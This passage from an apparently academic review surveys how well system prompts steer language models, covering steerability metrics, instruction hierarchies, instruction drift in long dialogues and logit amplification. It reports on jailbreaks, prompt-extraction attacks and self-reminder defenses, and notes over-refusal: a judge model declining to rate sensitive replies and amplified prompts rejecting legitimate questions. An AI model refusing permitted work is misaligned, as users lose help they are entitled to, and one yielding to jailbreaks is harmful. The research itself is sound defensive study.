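Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into a formal index in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*. They used a public collection of first-person statements that each fit or contradict a trait, such as agreeableness or conscientiousness. They put one or more statements into the system prompt as principles for the model to follow, then showed it a different statement about the same trait and asked whether it would say that. For example, a model given a principle about doing thorough work might be asked whether it would describe its own approach as haphazard.

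The answers give an estimate, in the form of a probability distribution, of how often the model shows the trait. The index compares these distributions using the Wasserstein distance D, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match another:

index = [D(unsteered, maximum) − D(steered, maximum)] / D(maximum, minimum)

"Maximum" is the distribution for a model that shows the trait in every answer, and "minimum" is the distribution for a model that never shows it. In the formal-replies example, the three distances are roughly 0.6, 0.3 and 1, so the index is (0.6 − 0.3) / 1 = 0.3. Miehling and colleagues describe the index as relative to how far the model could still move, which would give 0.5, but their formula divides by the whole scale. A model that went from 95% to 100% would score only 0.05, although no instruction could have done better. A low index can therefore mean that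 the model was hard to steer or that it was already near the target.

This affects one of their main findings, that models are easier to steer away from a trait than towards it. They tested six fairly small models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft. With one statement in the prompt, Llama 3 8B moved by an average of 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it. But a model can fall by an average of 0.56 only if it starts at least that high, which leaves it at most about 0.44 to rise. The starting point therefore explains part of the difference. The difference between models is clearer, as IBM's Granite 7B moved by only 0.05 towards a trait and 0.16 away from it.

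Adding statements usually moved a model further. Yes-or-no answers are easy to count, so the index needs no judge model. But a model can answer that it never starts arguments and still write an argumentative letter.

### Moving replies towards a chosen value

Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, scored written replies instead. Their procedure tests whether a candidate prompt moves a conversation towards a chosen value, such as benevolence. A classifier first checks whether the last two turns already express the value. The target model then writes the next turn under the candidate prompt, and the classifier checks that reply together with the turn before it. Each conversation ends in one of four outcomes, which carry different weights. These are the counts for benevolence in 1,000 conversations:

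| Outcome | Weight | Baseline prompt | Candidate prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value absent before, present after | +1 | 261 | 418 |
| Value present before and after | +1 | 318 | 361 |
| Value present before, absent after | −1 | 55 | 12 |
| Value absent before and after | −0.5 | 366 | 209 |

The weighted totals are 341 for the baseline prompt and 662.5 for the candidate. The last step rescales them so that the worst possible total becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. The best possible total is 1,000, and the worst is −373 − 313.5 = −686.5, which comes from losing the value in all 373 conversations that had it and failing to add it to the other 627. The candidate prompt therefore scores (662.5 + 686.5) / (1,000 + 686.5) = 0.80, and the baseline scores 0.61.

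Abbo and Belpaeme measured prompt steering toward ten values from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory. They steered only one model, Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, an old open model without safety training. The baseline prompt asked for a short response, and the candidate prompt also asked that the response align with a named value. The average score rose from 0.57 with the baseline to 0.83 with the candidate. Self-direction gained the most, from 0.39 to 0.85, and conformity the least, from 0.44 to 0.54.

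Their counts also allow the simpler calculation from the start of this section. Across the ten values, the share of conversations that expressed the requested value after the reply rose from 55% to 82%. That is 27 of the possible 45 percentage points, or 60%, which is a large effect for a few added words.

However, the figure depends on a mediocre classifier, which had a weighted average F1 of 0.66 when Abbo and Belpaeme checked it on labelled sentences. No humans rated the replies. Random classifier errors would tend to make the effect look smaller than it is. But if the classifier reacts to particular words, it could count a reply that merely mentions tradition as successfully steered towards it.

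*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) reached a much less favourable result with the same theory of values. The researchers added the name of a value to questions from a psychological questionnaire. Unrelated values changed the answers more than the relevant one did, and the researchers concluded that the models were not steerable to these values. One possible reason for the difference is that Abbo and Belpaeme explicitly told the model to write a reply that aligned with the value, instead of only naming it.

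Both tests also fail to measure how strongly a prompt steers the model. If a deployer wanted a slightly more cautious assistant, a prompt that made it extremely cautious would count as a success. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tests this with four target intensities, from strongly rejecting a value to strongly holding it, and estimates the intensity of the model's unsteered reply as a baseline.

### From a general aim to an exact word

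An instruction can be as loose as "be sympathetic" or as exact as "use the word 'sorry'". Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, built a benchmark called SteerEval to find out whether this affects control. It covers personality, sentiment and language features, and sets goals at three levels:

| Level | What the goal specifies | Personality example | Sentiment example |
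|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What to express | Autonomy | Enthusiasm |
| 2 | How to express it | Present decisions as one's own choice | Use celebratory emphasis |
| 3 | The exact wording | Include "self-authored" | Include "hooray" |

The researchers compared two kinds of prompts with three activation steering methods. One kind of prompt contained only an instruction, and the other added three pairs of good and bad replies. Among the activation methods, PCA and DiffMean calculate their edit from the model's existing activations, while RePS trains it on example replies.

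GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, gave each reply from 0 to 4 points for expressing the concept, for following the user's request and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which punishes a single bad result. A reply with 4, 4 and 1 gets 3 / (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/1) = 2, although its ordinary average is 3. Averaged over the three subject areas, the scores for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, were:

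| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Instruction only | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Instruction with examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| PCA | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

For this model, control weakened as the goal became more exact only with activation steering, not with prompting. DiffMean and RePS matched prompting on general aims but fell far behind on exact wording. This is unsurprising, since a prompt can contain the required word. The two other models showed a similar pattern, with one exception. When Llama 3.1 8B had only an instruction, its score for language features fell from 3.14 at level 2 to 2.10 at level 3. Adding three pairs of examples raised the level 3 score to 3.15.

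Many replies still fail at a stable score of about 3. With only an instruction, Gemma averaged 2.57 out of 4 for expressing the concept in the level 3 sentiment tests. If the judge had given only 0s and 4s, about 64% of replies would have contained the required wording. A text search could have given the exact percentage.

The prompt writer's task is harder when it cannot put the desired words into the instruction. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) describes a test that gave people five attempts to make a model rewrite one headline into another without using the target headline's words. People also judged the results, and steerability was poor across five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Similarly, when a deployer wants a tactful letter to the bereaved employee's manager, the prompt writer can demand a formal greeting but has to describe tact indirectly.

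### Changes that nobody asked for

A prompt can achieve its aim and still make the reply worse in other ways. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured such side effects in rewritten texts. They used formulas to score reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length, each from 0 to 1. Each text is therefore a point in four dimensions, and a rewrite moves it to another point.

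Suppose a user asks for a text to be 0.3 more formal, and the model makes it 0.3 more formal and 0.4 longer. The formality changed exactly as requested, but the text moved a total distance of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The side-effect score is the distance moved at right angles to the request, here the 0.4 change in length, divided by the total distance, so it is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the Llama models on this measure, had a median side-effect score of 0.718, which means the movement at right angles to the request was about as large as the movement along it. Prompt engineering, which included telling the model not to change anything else, did not solve the problem. Generating many rewrites and keeping the best one helped, but took a lot of compute. The test deliberately included unusual combinations, such as more formal but shorter, so side effects may be smaller for common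 requests. Still, a deployer who adds "keep a formal tone" should check whether replies also become longer or harder to read.

Steering may also make a model's writing less fluent. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting, fine-tuning and three forms of activation steering on four small open models, each with and without training to follow instructions. In the first task, the model received a generic request such as "Tell a story" and had to include a concept such as carrots. A larger model, OLMo 2 32B, rated the results.

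On the versions without instruction training, activation steering could introduce the concept, but only by making the text much less fluent. One steered model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". On the versions with instruction training, the kind companies use as chatbots, activation steering barely introduced the concept. Prompting and fine-tuning did better on both concept and fluency, even though the prompts were simple, such as telling the model that it specialised in carrots.

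In the second task, Macocco and colleagues gave the models messages designed to provoke toxic text and tried to keep the replies harmless. Prompting and fine-tuning were less effective here than all three forms of activation steering. The researchers drew the prompts at random from a list of ten instructions, such as to be positive or to write like a caring friend. They acknowledge that better prompts might have done more, and toxicity was the only behaviour they tried to suppress. Even so, evidence that a prompt can add a topic does not show that it can suppress a behaviour, particularly when the user's message encourages it.

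The study also found that perplexity did not correlate with the judge's fluency ratings. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and many researchers treat a low value as a sign of fluency. But endless repetition also has low perplexity, because it is highly predictable. The number of different words divided by the total number of words had a correlation of 0.81 with the ratings. The carrot sentence has 6 different words out of 10, a ratio of 0.6. Repeated ten times, it still has 6 different words but out of 100, so the ratio falls to 0.06.

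Results from newer tests are also mixed. *RealControlBench* (2026), which covers five areas including reasoning and software tool use, found that no steering method was best in every area and that prompting remained a strong baseline. Gains in the target behaviour sometimes came with lower accuracy on the task.

### When high steerability is a danger

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested how far a system prompt could change a model's position on restricting human rights. They had GPT-4.1 write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right. In one, the authorities make people in a hurricane shelter wear wristbands that track their movements. The target model wrote a paragraph on whether the action was acceptable, and GPT-4.1 rated the paragraph from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly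 endorses it).

Each model answered with no system prompt, with one that made it a "staunch defender of individual rights", and with one that made it an equally staunch defender of government authority. Its steerability score was its highest average rating minus its lowest, so the maximum was 4. This score is normally the gap between the two opposed prompts, not the shift from the baseline. A model that averaged 3.0 without a system prompt and 1.5 and 4.6 with the two prompts would score 3.1, although neither prompt moved it by more than 1.6.

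In this part of the study, the average score in English was 3.10 (78% of the maximum), higher than in Romanian or Chinese. Gemma 3 27B had one of the lowest ratings without a system prompt, at 2.27, yet came close to 5 when the prompt favoured government authority, so its default caution did not predict how it would respond to an instruction. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 in English under the same prompt, but its ratings varied much more in Romanian and Chinese, so a deployer who tested it only in English would overestimate its resistance to steering.

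A model that argues for government authority when told to is following its instructions, which is what someone preparing for a debate would want. The danger is that users usually cannot see the system prompt. An official who asks whether an emergency measure is acceptable may mistake the answer for a balanced assessment when one hidden sentence has determined it. Anyone who controls the system prompt can steer answers this way, whether they are an honest deployer, a dishonest one or an attacker who has gained access.

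High steerability also makes the prompt writer's mistakes more harmful. Suppose a user is writing a letter about a death, and the prompt writer misreads "I won't be in this week" as news of a holiday and asks for a cheerful tone. A highly steerable model would write a cheerful letter, while a less steerable one might ignore the instruction because it clearly doesn't fit the message.

### Who rated the replies

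Language models supplied the main ratings in three of these seven studies, and people did so in only one:

| Study | What rated the replies | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Miehling and colleagues | A count of yes-or-no answers | None |
| Abbo and Belpaeme | A classifier | None |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | None (people checked the dataset) |
| *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* | People | All |
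| Chang and colleagues | Formulas | None (people reviewed rewrites flagged as invalid) |
| Macocco and colleagues | OLMo 2 32B | The researchers rated 1,400 texts as a check |
| Samway and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Two students rated 100 replies as a check |

A judge model can share the prompt writer's biases, especially if both come from the same developer. If the prompt writer equates formality with respect, a similar judge may do the same, and both would approve a reply that the bereaved employee finds cold. The score would then measure agreement between two similar models. In the human-rights study, GPT-4.1 both wrote the scenarios and rated the replies.

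This bias is not always large. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports on a panel of judges that included a Llama model rating its own replies. When the researchers removed that judge, no result changed by more than 2 percentage points. But the researchers were counting one specific behaviour, and the bias could be larger for a matter of taste such as tact.

Human ratings are a useful check on GPT-4.1's ratings only where people agree. The two students in the human-rights study gave the same rating to 56% of replies and were within one point on 95%. GPT-4.1 matched one student exactly on 80% and the other on 62%, so it agreed with each of them more than they agreed with each other. This agreement is reassuring for large differences such as 3.10 points, but less so for small ones. The 100 replies included none from Gemma 3 or Claude Sonnet 4, the models with the highest and lowest steerability.

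Macocco and colleagues found that their judge's scores agreed well with human ratings for concepts and toxicity, but were too high for whether a text followed the request. For example, some models asked to "explain a belief" only defined the word "belief". The judge often gave these replies full marks, while the human raters gave them half.

Some judges also refuse to give ratings. Samway and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 4 as their judge, but it declined to rate more than half of the replies. If a judge refuses mostly on sensitive material, the ratings a deployer most needs will be missing.

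Refusals by the target model can cause the opposite problem by raising its score. In the toxicity test, the judge had to ignore whether a reply was relevant or complete, so a polite refusal could earn full marks. The rating of how well the reply followed the request might have revealed this, but the judge's safety training often prevented it from giving that rating. To measure over-refusal, researchers need harmless messages that resemble harmful ones, like the 30 that Sharma and colleagues used for Sysformer. The tests of personas, values, exact wording, human rights and fluency included no such messages.

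### What 300 successful trials establish

Most of these results are averages, which can hide failures. An average of 3.12 out of 4 could mean that nearly every reply was fairly good, or that 78% scored 4 and 22% scored 0. When a user writes about a death, a deployer needs to know how often the reply is unacceptable.

Suppose that a deployer tests an auxiliary prompt on 300 independent messages and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is:

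(1 − p)³⁰⁰

With p at 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A prompt that fails once in every 100 messages would therefore pass the test about 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

After 300 trials without a failure, a deployer can rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. SteerEval has 30 test questions for each concept, so even a perfect result on one concept would leave an upper bound of nearly 10%.

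The trials must also be independent. If the deployer writes ten messages and runs each one 30 times, all 300 replies may succeed because those ten messages are easy. In the worst case, the test is equivalent to only ten trials, which raises the upper bound to 26%. If the judge misses half of all failures, finding none in 300 independent trials gives an upper bound of about 2% instead of 1%.

Finally, the bound applies only to the kind of conversation tested, so a deployer who tests 300 opening messages has no bound on how often the instruction fails by the twentieth turn. Miehling et al. and Xu et al. both list the lack of multi-turn conversations as a limitation of their benchmarks. *RealControlBench* includes them and found that models with improved target behaviour could still be weak at carrying out follow-up requests.

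## When do models stop following injected instructions?

An auxiliary prompt that works on every opening message can still fail later in the conversation. The user may make a conflicting request, many turns may separate the prompt from the latest message, or other instructions may accumulate. An instruction can also fail from the start if the model's training discouraged the requested behaviour. Repeating or rewording the instruction can fix some of these failures, but not all.

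### When the user asks for something else

Suppose the office assistant's system prompt limits every reply to 100 words, and an employee asks for a detailed two-page report. The target model cannot follow both instructions, so its developer has to train it to put the deployer's rule first.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by their source. System messages rank first, user messages second and the output of tools, such as web pages, last. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales chatbot should switch to Spanish if a user asks, but if the user tells it to become a gardening helper, it should ignore the request, or refuse if it cannot otherwise continue.

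To teach the model to follow compatible instructions from different levels, the researchers split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and put the parts at different levels. They trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. To teach it to ignore lower-level instructions that conflict with higher-level ones, they added such an instruction and trained the model to answer as if it were absent.

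Resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63% and resistance to jailbreaks by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. As a side effect, the model refused some harmless messages, mostly ones that looked like attacks.

Wallace and colleagues also tried describing the ranking in a system message instead of training the model on it. This worked far less well than the training, although adding the description to the trained model sometimes helped further. An auxiliary prompt that states its own priority therefore depends on the model already being trained to follow such priorities.

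A product can also have more sources of instructions than this training covers. It can have at least five: the model's developer, the deployer's static prompt, the prompt writer, the user and outside tools. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a five-level hierarchy and notes that no earlier published recipe had more than three or four levels.

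### How often the deployer's rule wins

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested very simple conflicts. They combined 100 ordinary tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of contradictory rules, such as using at least 10 sentences and using fewer than 5. They put the deployer's rule in the system message, and the task and the opposing rule in the user's message. They also swapped the rules in each pair, which gave 100 × 6 × 2 = 1,200 cases, and used a program to check which rule each reply followed.

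The table gives the percentage of replies that followed the deployer's rule, for the shorter version of the prompts:

| Model | No conflict | Conflict | Conflict, with "You must always follow this constraint" | Conflict, with both rules labelled and ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 | 75.8 |
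| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 71.4 |

A model that ignored the roles and always chose, for example, lowercase over capitals would score 50%, because each rule was the deployer's half the time. All the scores in the second column are lower, so the models tended to follow the user's rule or satisfy neither. The two smallest models hardly ever gave the deployer's rule priority.

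Labelling helped much more than emphasis. In the last column, the prompt labels the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and includes an instruction to follow the first if they conflict. When the researchers moved this guidance from the system message to the user message, all six models improved, some slightly and others considerably. Naming the conflict evidently mattered more than putting the guidance in the system message, which has more authority.

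The models rarely mentioned the conflict. GPT-4o acknowledged it in 12.0% of cases. When it did, it almost never followed the user's rule alone, but more than half of those replies satisfied neither rule. When it didn't, a user would have no sign that the deployer had asked for something different.

The test has two weaknesses as a guide to current products. All six models date from 2024, so the percentages may be badly out of date. Also, many deployers would happily let the user decide how long a blog post should be. A model that drops a length instruction when the user contradicts it might still follow a rule about safety or tone, but Geng and colleagues did not test such rules.

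Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used more realistic rules in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, adapting 14 system prompts that people had written for chatbots on OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat, a similar service. One prompt tells an assistant to write sales emails and stay on that subject. A user asks for an email to Tim Cook requesting help cancelling an Apple TV subscription. GPT-4o declined and asked for details of a product to sell, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email.

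The researchers wrote 239 test cases of this kind, some compatible with the system prompt and some in conflict with it. They also built 504 cases that distract the model with examples of an unrelated task, and reused attacks from a game in which players try to break each other's prompts. These are the percentages of cases that each model passed:

| Model | Realistic cases | Distraction | Attacks from the game |
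|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64.4 | 48.2 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 65.3 | 54.6 | 85.6 |
| o3-mini | 83.3 | 81.5 | 84.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.9 | 69.0 | 56.4 |

GPT-4o judged the first two sets, and its verdicts matched the researchers' on 94% of a sample of 134 replies. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they reply. Both did much better on the distraction cases than their ordinary counterparts, GPT-4o and V3. Mu and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model find the relevant rule in a long input but does less to settle a conflict. On the realistic cases, R1 scored no better than V3, which fits this suggestion, but o3-mini scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o.

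### When instructions accumulate

Deployers tend to respond to each new problem by adding another rule. The prompts that Mu and colleagues collected contained an average of 5.1 guardrails, or rules that a reply clearly either follows or breaks. In one prompt with seven guardrails, the chatbot plays Carlos, a duck in Baltimore's harbour. He may only quack and act, must not hint at his secret backstory, and may reveal it only to a user who types an exact phrase.

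The researchers tested how many rules a model can handle by adding between 1 and 20 guardrails to the prompt for an adventure game. Each guardrail required the model to include specific text under a given condition, such as when the user sent a particular message. The guardrails did not contradict each other, and the user was not attacking the model. The models followed a few guardrails reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number rose, although o3-mini did better than the others.

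When a reply has to satisfy several rules at once, some decline is expected even if the model follows each rule as reliably as before. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all of five rules 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time and all of twenty 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. A fall to almost zero suggests that the rules also interfere with each other. In the realistic cases, adding only a list of banned words made the test significantly harder for Llama 3.1 8B.

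A static prompt is especially exposed to this problem because it has to contain every rule that might apply. A prompt writer can send only the rules that fit the current message, but it may choose the wrong ones. Suppose a model obeys the relevant rule in 60% of replies when the prompt contains all twenty rules, and in 90% when it contains only that rule. If every wrong choice led to a failure, a prompt writer that picks the right rule 80% of the time would achieve 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% compliance. One that picks the right rule 60% of the time would achieve 54%, which is worse than sending the full list. The break-even accuracy is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 67%. Rules that would have serious consequences if broken should stay in the static prompt in any case, so that a wrong choice cannot remove them.

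### When the conversation grows long

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how well models keep following an instruction over a conversation in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They wrote 100 system prompts, each with a test question and a small program to score the answer. For "Always reply in French", the program estimates the probability that the reply is in French.

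Two copies of the same model, each with a different system prompt, then held an eight-round conversation. At every round, the researchers replaced the latest message with the test question, scored the answer and then let the original conversation continue. This measured how closely the model followed its instruction at that point without affecting later rounds.

In 200 conversations with another copy of itself, Llama 2 70B followed its system prompt less and less as the conversations went on. It also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it could only infer from that copy's messages. It still drifted from its own prompt when the other copy had no system prompt, so a conflicting persona was not the only cause. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its system prompt.

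Li and colleagues suspect that attention is the cause. They tracked one attention unit in a smaller Llama 2 model through 12 conversations. Its attention to the system prompt stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then fell sharply between one turn and the next. If longer text merely diluted the instruction, attention would have fallen gradually, including during each reply.

They offer a geometric explanation for the steps. In their simplified model, the existing input limits generated text to a narrow range of directions in the language model's internal space. A user's message can lie outside that range, so each new one widens it and weakens the instruction's effect. However, they acknowledge that their measurements show only that attention and obedience fall together, not that one causes the other. The user's words may also act as evidence against the instruction, as in the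 theory of good and bad components, regardless of the attention weights.

The distraction cases from Mu and colleagues fit this account. Examples of an unrelated task usually distracted the model more when they were spread over several turns than when they were all in one message. Adding more examples made the test harder only when they were spread over several turns. These results came from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers had already trained to follow system prompts more closely.

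### When the requirements keep changing

Real users also revise what they want. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) simulates this with EvolIF, a benchmark of 150 dialogues. The simulated user adds, changes and drops requirements, and also switches to new topics and returns to old ones. A turn succeeds only if the reply meets every current requirement. The dialogue continues until the model fails three turns in a row, which represents the point where a user would lose patience.

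| Model | Average turns before the dialogue ended | Successful turns | Longest run of successes | Robustness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.32 | 14.09 | 8.80 | 66.40 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 16.36 | 11.41 | 7.17 | 60.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.64 | 4.62 | 3.38 | 44.42 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.10 | 3.90 | 2.76 | 39.37 |

Robustness is the share of successful turns in each dialogue, averaged over all dialogues. It cannot reach 100%, because every completed dialogue ends with three failures. A 19-turn dialogue can score at most 16/19, or 84%.

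Jia and colleagues also report that models rarely recovered from a mistake. After a failed turn, GPT-5 succeeded on the next one only 29.09% of the time. The stopping rule exaggerates this weakness too. Suppose a model fails one turn, recovers on the next, and keeps succeeding until it fails its last three turns. Three of its four failures are followed by another turn, and it succeeds on only one of those turns, so its recovery rate is 33%.

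Compliance depended heavily on the kind of requirement. All ten models in the study avoided a forbidden keyword at least 79% of the time, but seven of them used a keyword the exact number of times required in fewer than 30% of attempts, compared with 90.67% for GPT-5. Geng and colleagues likewise found that models handled a choice between two languages more reliably than a word count. A prompt writer should therefore prefer "do not mention the deadline" to "mention the deadline exactly twice".

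For 50 of the dialogues, the researchers compared runs with and without a system prompt that described the overall task. With the prompt, Gemini's robustness rose from 52.22% to 61.49%, and its dialogues lasted nearly five turns longer. DeepSeek's robustness rose from 43.27% to 46.27%, while Llama 4's fell from 37.54% to 35.65%. The differences for DeepSeek and Llama 4 may be due to chance, since GPT-5's score moved by almost five points when the number of dialogues rose from 30 to 150.

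All the requirements that EvolIF tracks come from the user, so the comparison shows that a general description of the job can help a strong model follow the user's requirements. It does not show that the model follows the deployer's. The result is still encouraging for auxiliary prompts because it suggests that added text can help a model manage a long conversation even when the text contains none of the specific requirements.

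### When the instruction goes against a trained habit

Some instructions fail at the very start of a conversation, even when no user objects to them. Developers train chat models to be helpful, knowledgeable and articulate, and an instruction to act otherwise works against that training. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) gives the example of a model playing a six-year-old child that, when asked for the melting point of iron, correctly answers 1,538 degrees Celsius.

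The experiments covered five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. One test told the model to act as a specialist, such as a medical assistant, and to refuse questions outside its field. With an ordinary system prompt, the models accepted 53–99% of questions within their field and refused 18–66% of those outside it. These ranges come from the paper's table, but its text gives narrower ones, 85–99% and 18–58%. Llama 3.1 8B accepted nearly every question, so the instruction to specialise had little effect on it.

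The models also had trouble pretending to be less able. Qwen 2.5 14B solved 91% of a set of school mathematics problems when told to imitate a weak student and 92.5% when told to imitate a strong one.

The same problem could affect a service for bereaved people that wants its assistant to listen without offering solutions. A model with a strong tendency to help might still reply with a list of practical steps. An instruction to write a formal letter should be easier to follow, because it specifies how the model should help instead of requiring it to withhold help.

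Long, detailed system prompts can weaken some trained habits. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a search for unwanted behaviours that Claude models had learned from their training data. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made these behaviours much rarer but did not eliminate them. The researchers suggest that the prompts' detailed descriptions of good behaviour may directly oppose some of the bad habits.

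### Turning up the strength of a system prompt

Dong and colleagues propose a stronger remedy. At every token, the software runs the model once with the deployer's system prompt and once with a standard one, such as "You are a helpful assistant". It then exaggerates the difference:

adjusted score = score with the deployer's prompt + α × (score with the deployer's prompt − score with the standard prompt)

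The scores are logits, the numbers a model computes for each token before converting them into probabilities. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary prompting. Pei and colleagues used nearly the same calculation against toxic text, but they compared the prompt with no prompt and counted ordinary prompting as α = 1.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a reply can begin in only two ways, with a refusal or with an answer. The first two columns below are invented, and the formula gives the other two:

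| Probability of refusing | Standard prompt | Deployer's prompt (α = 0) | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question outside the field | 1% | 30% | 95% | 99.9% |
| Question within the field | 1% | 3% | 9% | 22% |

The method turns a weak tendency to refuse off-topic questions into a strong one. But the deployer's prompt also makes the model slightly too cautious about legitimate questions, and the method amplifies that caution too.

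The experiments show the same trade-off. These are the percentages for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Setting | Accepted within the field | Refused outside the field | Refused when disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 98.89 | 17.93 | 1.37 |
| α = 1 | 72.54 | 60.63 | 15.37 |
| α = 2 | 43.89 | 80.71 | 30.35 |
| α = 3, compared with an opposite prompt | 96.15 | 62.84 | 4.84 |

The last column covers off-topic questions that an adversary has reworded to look acceptable. At α = 2, the model rejected more than half of the questions it was supposed to answer. The paper claims that acceptance stayed stable or rose as the strength increased, but in its main results acceptance fell for all five models.

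The last row comes from a variant that replaces the standard prompt with a description of the unwanted behaviour, here an overly helpful assistant that answers every question. The variant kept acceptance high, but almost all the disguised questions still got through.

Setting the strength α too high also damages other abilities. At α = 2, Qwen 2.5 14B convincingly imitated a weak student, solving only 11% of the problems, but it solved just 75.5% when imitating a strong student. Dong and colleagues recommend starting with α between 0.5 and 1.

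The method requires the logits for every token from two runs of the model and takes about twice the computation of ordinary prompting. Many commercial services return only the finished text or a limited set of probabilities, so the researchers used open models. Deployers steering a closed model cannot strengthen an instruction this way and can only change its wording, position or frequency.

### When users push on purpose

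Some users try to make a model break the deployer's rules. They may claim authority they do not have, hide the purpose of a request, or keep trying until something works. This differs from an ordinary conflict because the user adapts to whatever the deployer does.

Resisting attacks and following instructions in ordinary use are separate skills. GPT-4o passed 85.6% of the attack cases from Mu and colleagues but 65.3% of the realistic ones, in which nobody used special tricks. The two sets may not be equally difficult, but a deployer can't assume that a model that resists attacks will also stay on topic with a polite customer.

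Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank its instructions but still expected it to be vulnerable to powerful attacks. The theory of counter-evidence suggests that text alone is a weak defence because a persistent user can keep adding words that outweigh the deployer's.

### What restating an instruction can repair

The most direct remedy for fading is to run the prompt writer at every turn and place its instruction after the latest message, so that the instruction is never more than a turn old. Li and colleagues tried repeating the system prompt before each of the user's messages, but got a better balance between stability and general performance from split-softmax, a method that increases the model's attention to the system prompt. Mu and colleagues later saw little benefit from split-softmax. It also requires access to the model's internals, so repetition is the practical choice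 for a closed model. Repetition keeps the instruction recent, but the user's earlier messages remain in the conversation and can still weaken its effect.

Restating also works well for requirements that change, as long as the prompt writer sends only the current list and not the whole history. If the bereaved employee first asks for a long letter and later for a short one, the auxiliary prompt should mention only the short one. Software can store the list exactly, whereas a model has to reconstruct it from the conversation each time. But the prompt writer still has to detect when a user changes a requirement, and it can make the same mistakes as the target model.

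When a user's request openly conflicts with the deployer's rule, explaining how the two relate is more useful than repeating the rule. Geng and colleagues' labels raised GPT-4o's obedience from 47.0% to 71.4%, but they consider such labels impractical for many real applications because a deployer does not know in advance what the user will ask. A per-input prompt writer avoids this problem because it receives the user's message first. For the two-page report, it could write: "The user wants two pages. The limit of 100 words takes priority, so offer a summary and explain why it is short." Geng and colleagues did not test prompts of this kind, and even with labels, no model followed the deployer's rule in more than 81% of cases.

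Repeating an instruction is less effective against a trained habit, because the model has usually received the instruction already but given it too little weight. Better wording can help somewhat. On a test of following precise instructions, Dong and colleagues worded the same requirements in five ways, and Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8%. That difference is worthwhile, but much smaller than the changes they achieved by adjusting the logits.

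Reminders can also reduce deliberate misuse without stopping it. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (2023), Xie, Yi and colleagues placed every user message between two reminders to be responsible and avoid harmful content. The success rate of jailbreaks fell from 67.21% to 19.34%. However, an attacker can try different attacks to find ones that work. If each attempt had an independent 19% chance of success, someone who tried five times would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because some attacks nearly always work and others nearly always fail.

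Another option is to restate the instruction after the model has replied. Mu and colleagues fed replies back to their fine-tuned Llama 3 models and told the models to edit the replies to fit the system prompt better. The results were mixed, which suggests that a model that breaks a rule may also be poor at noticing the mistake.

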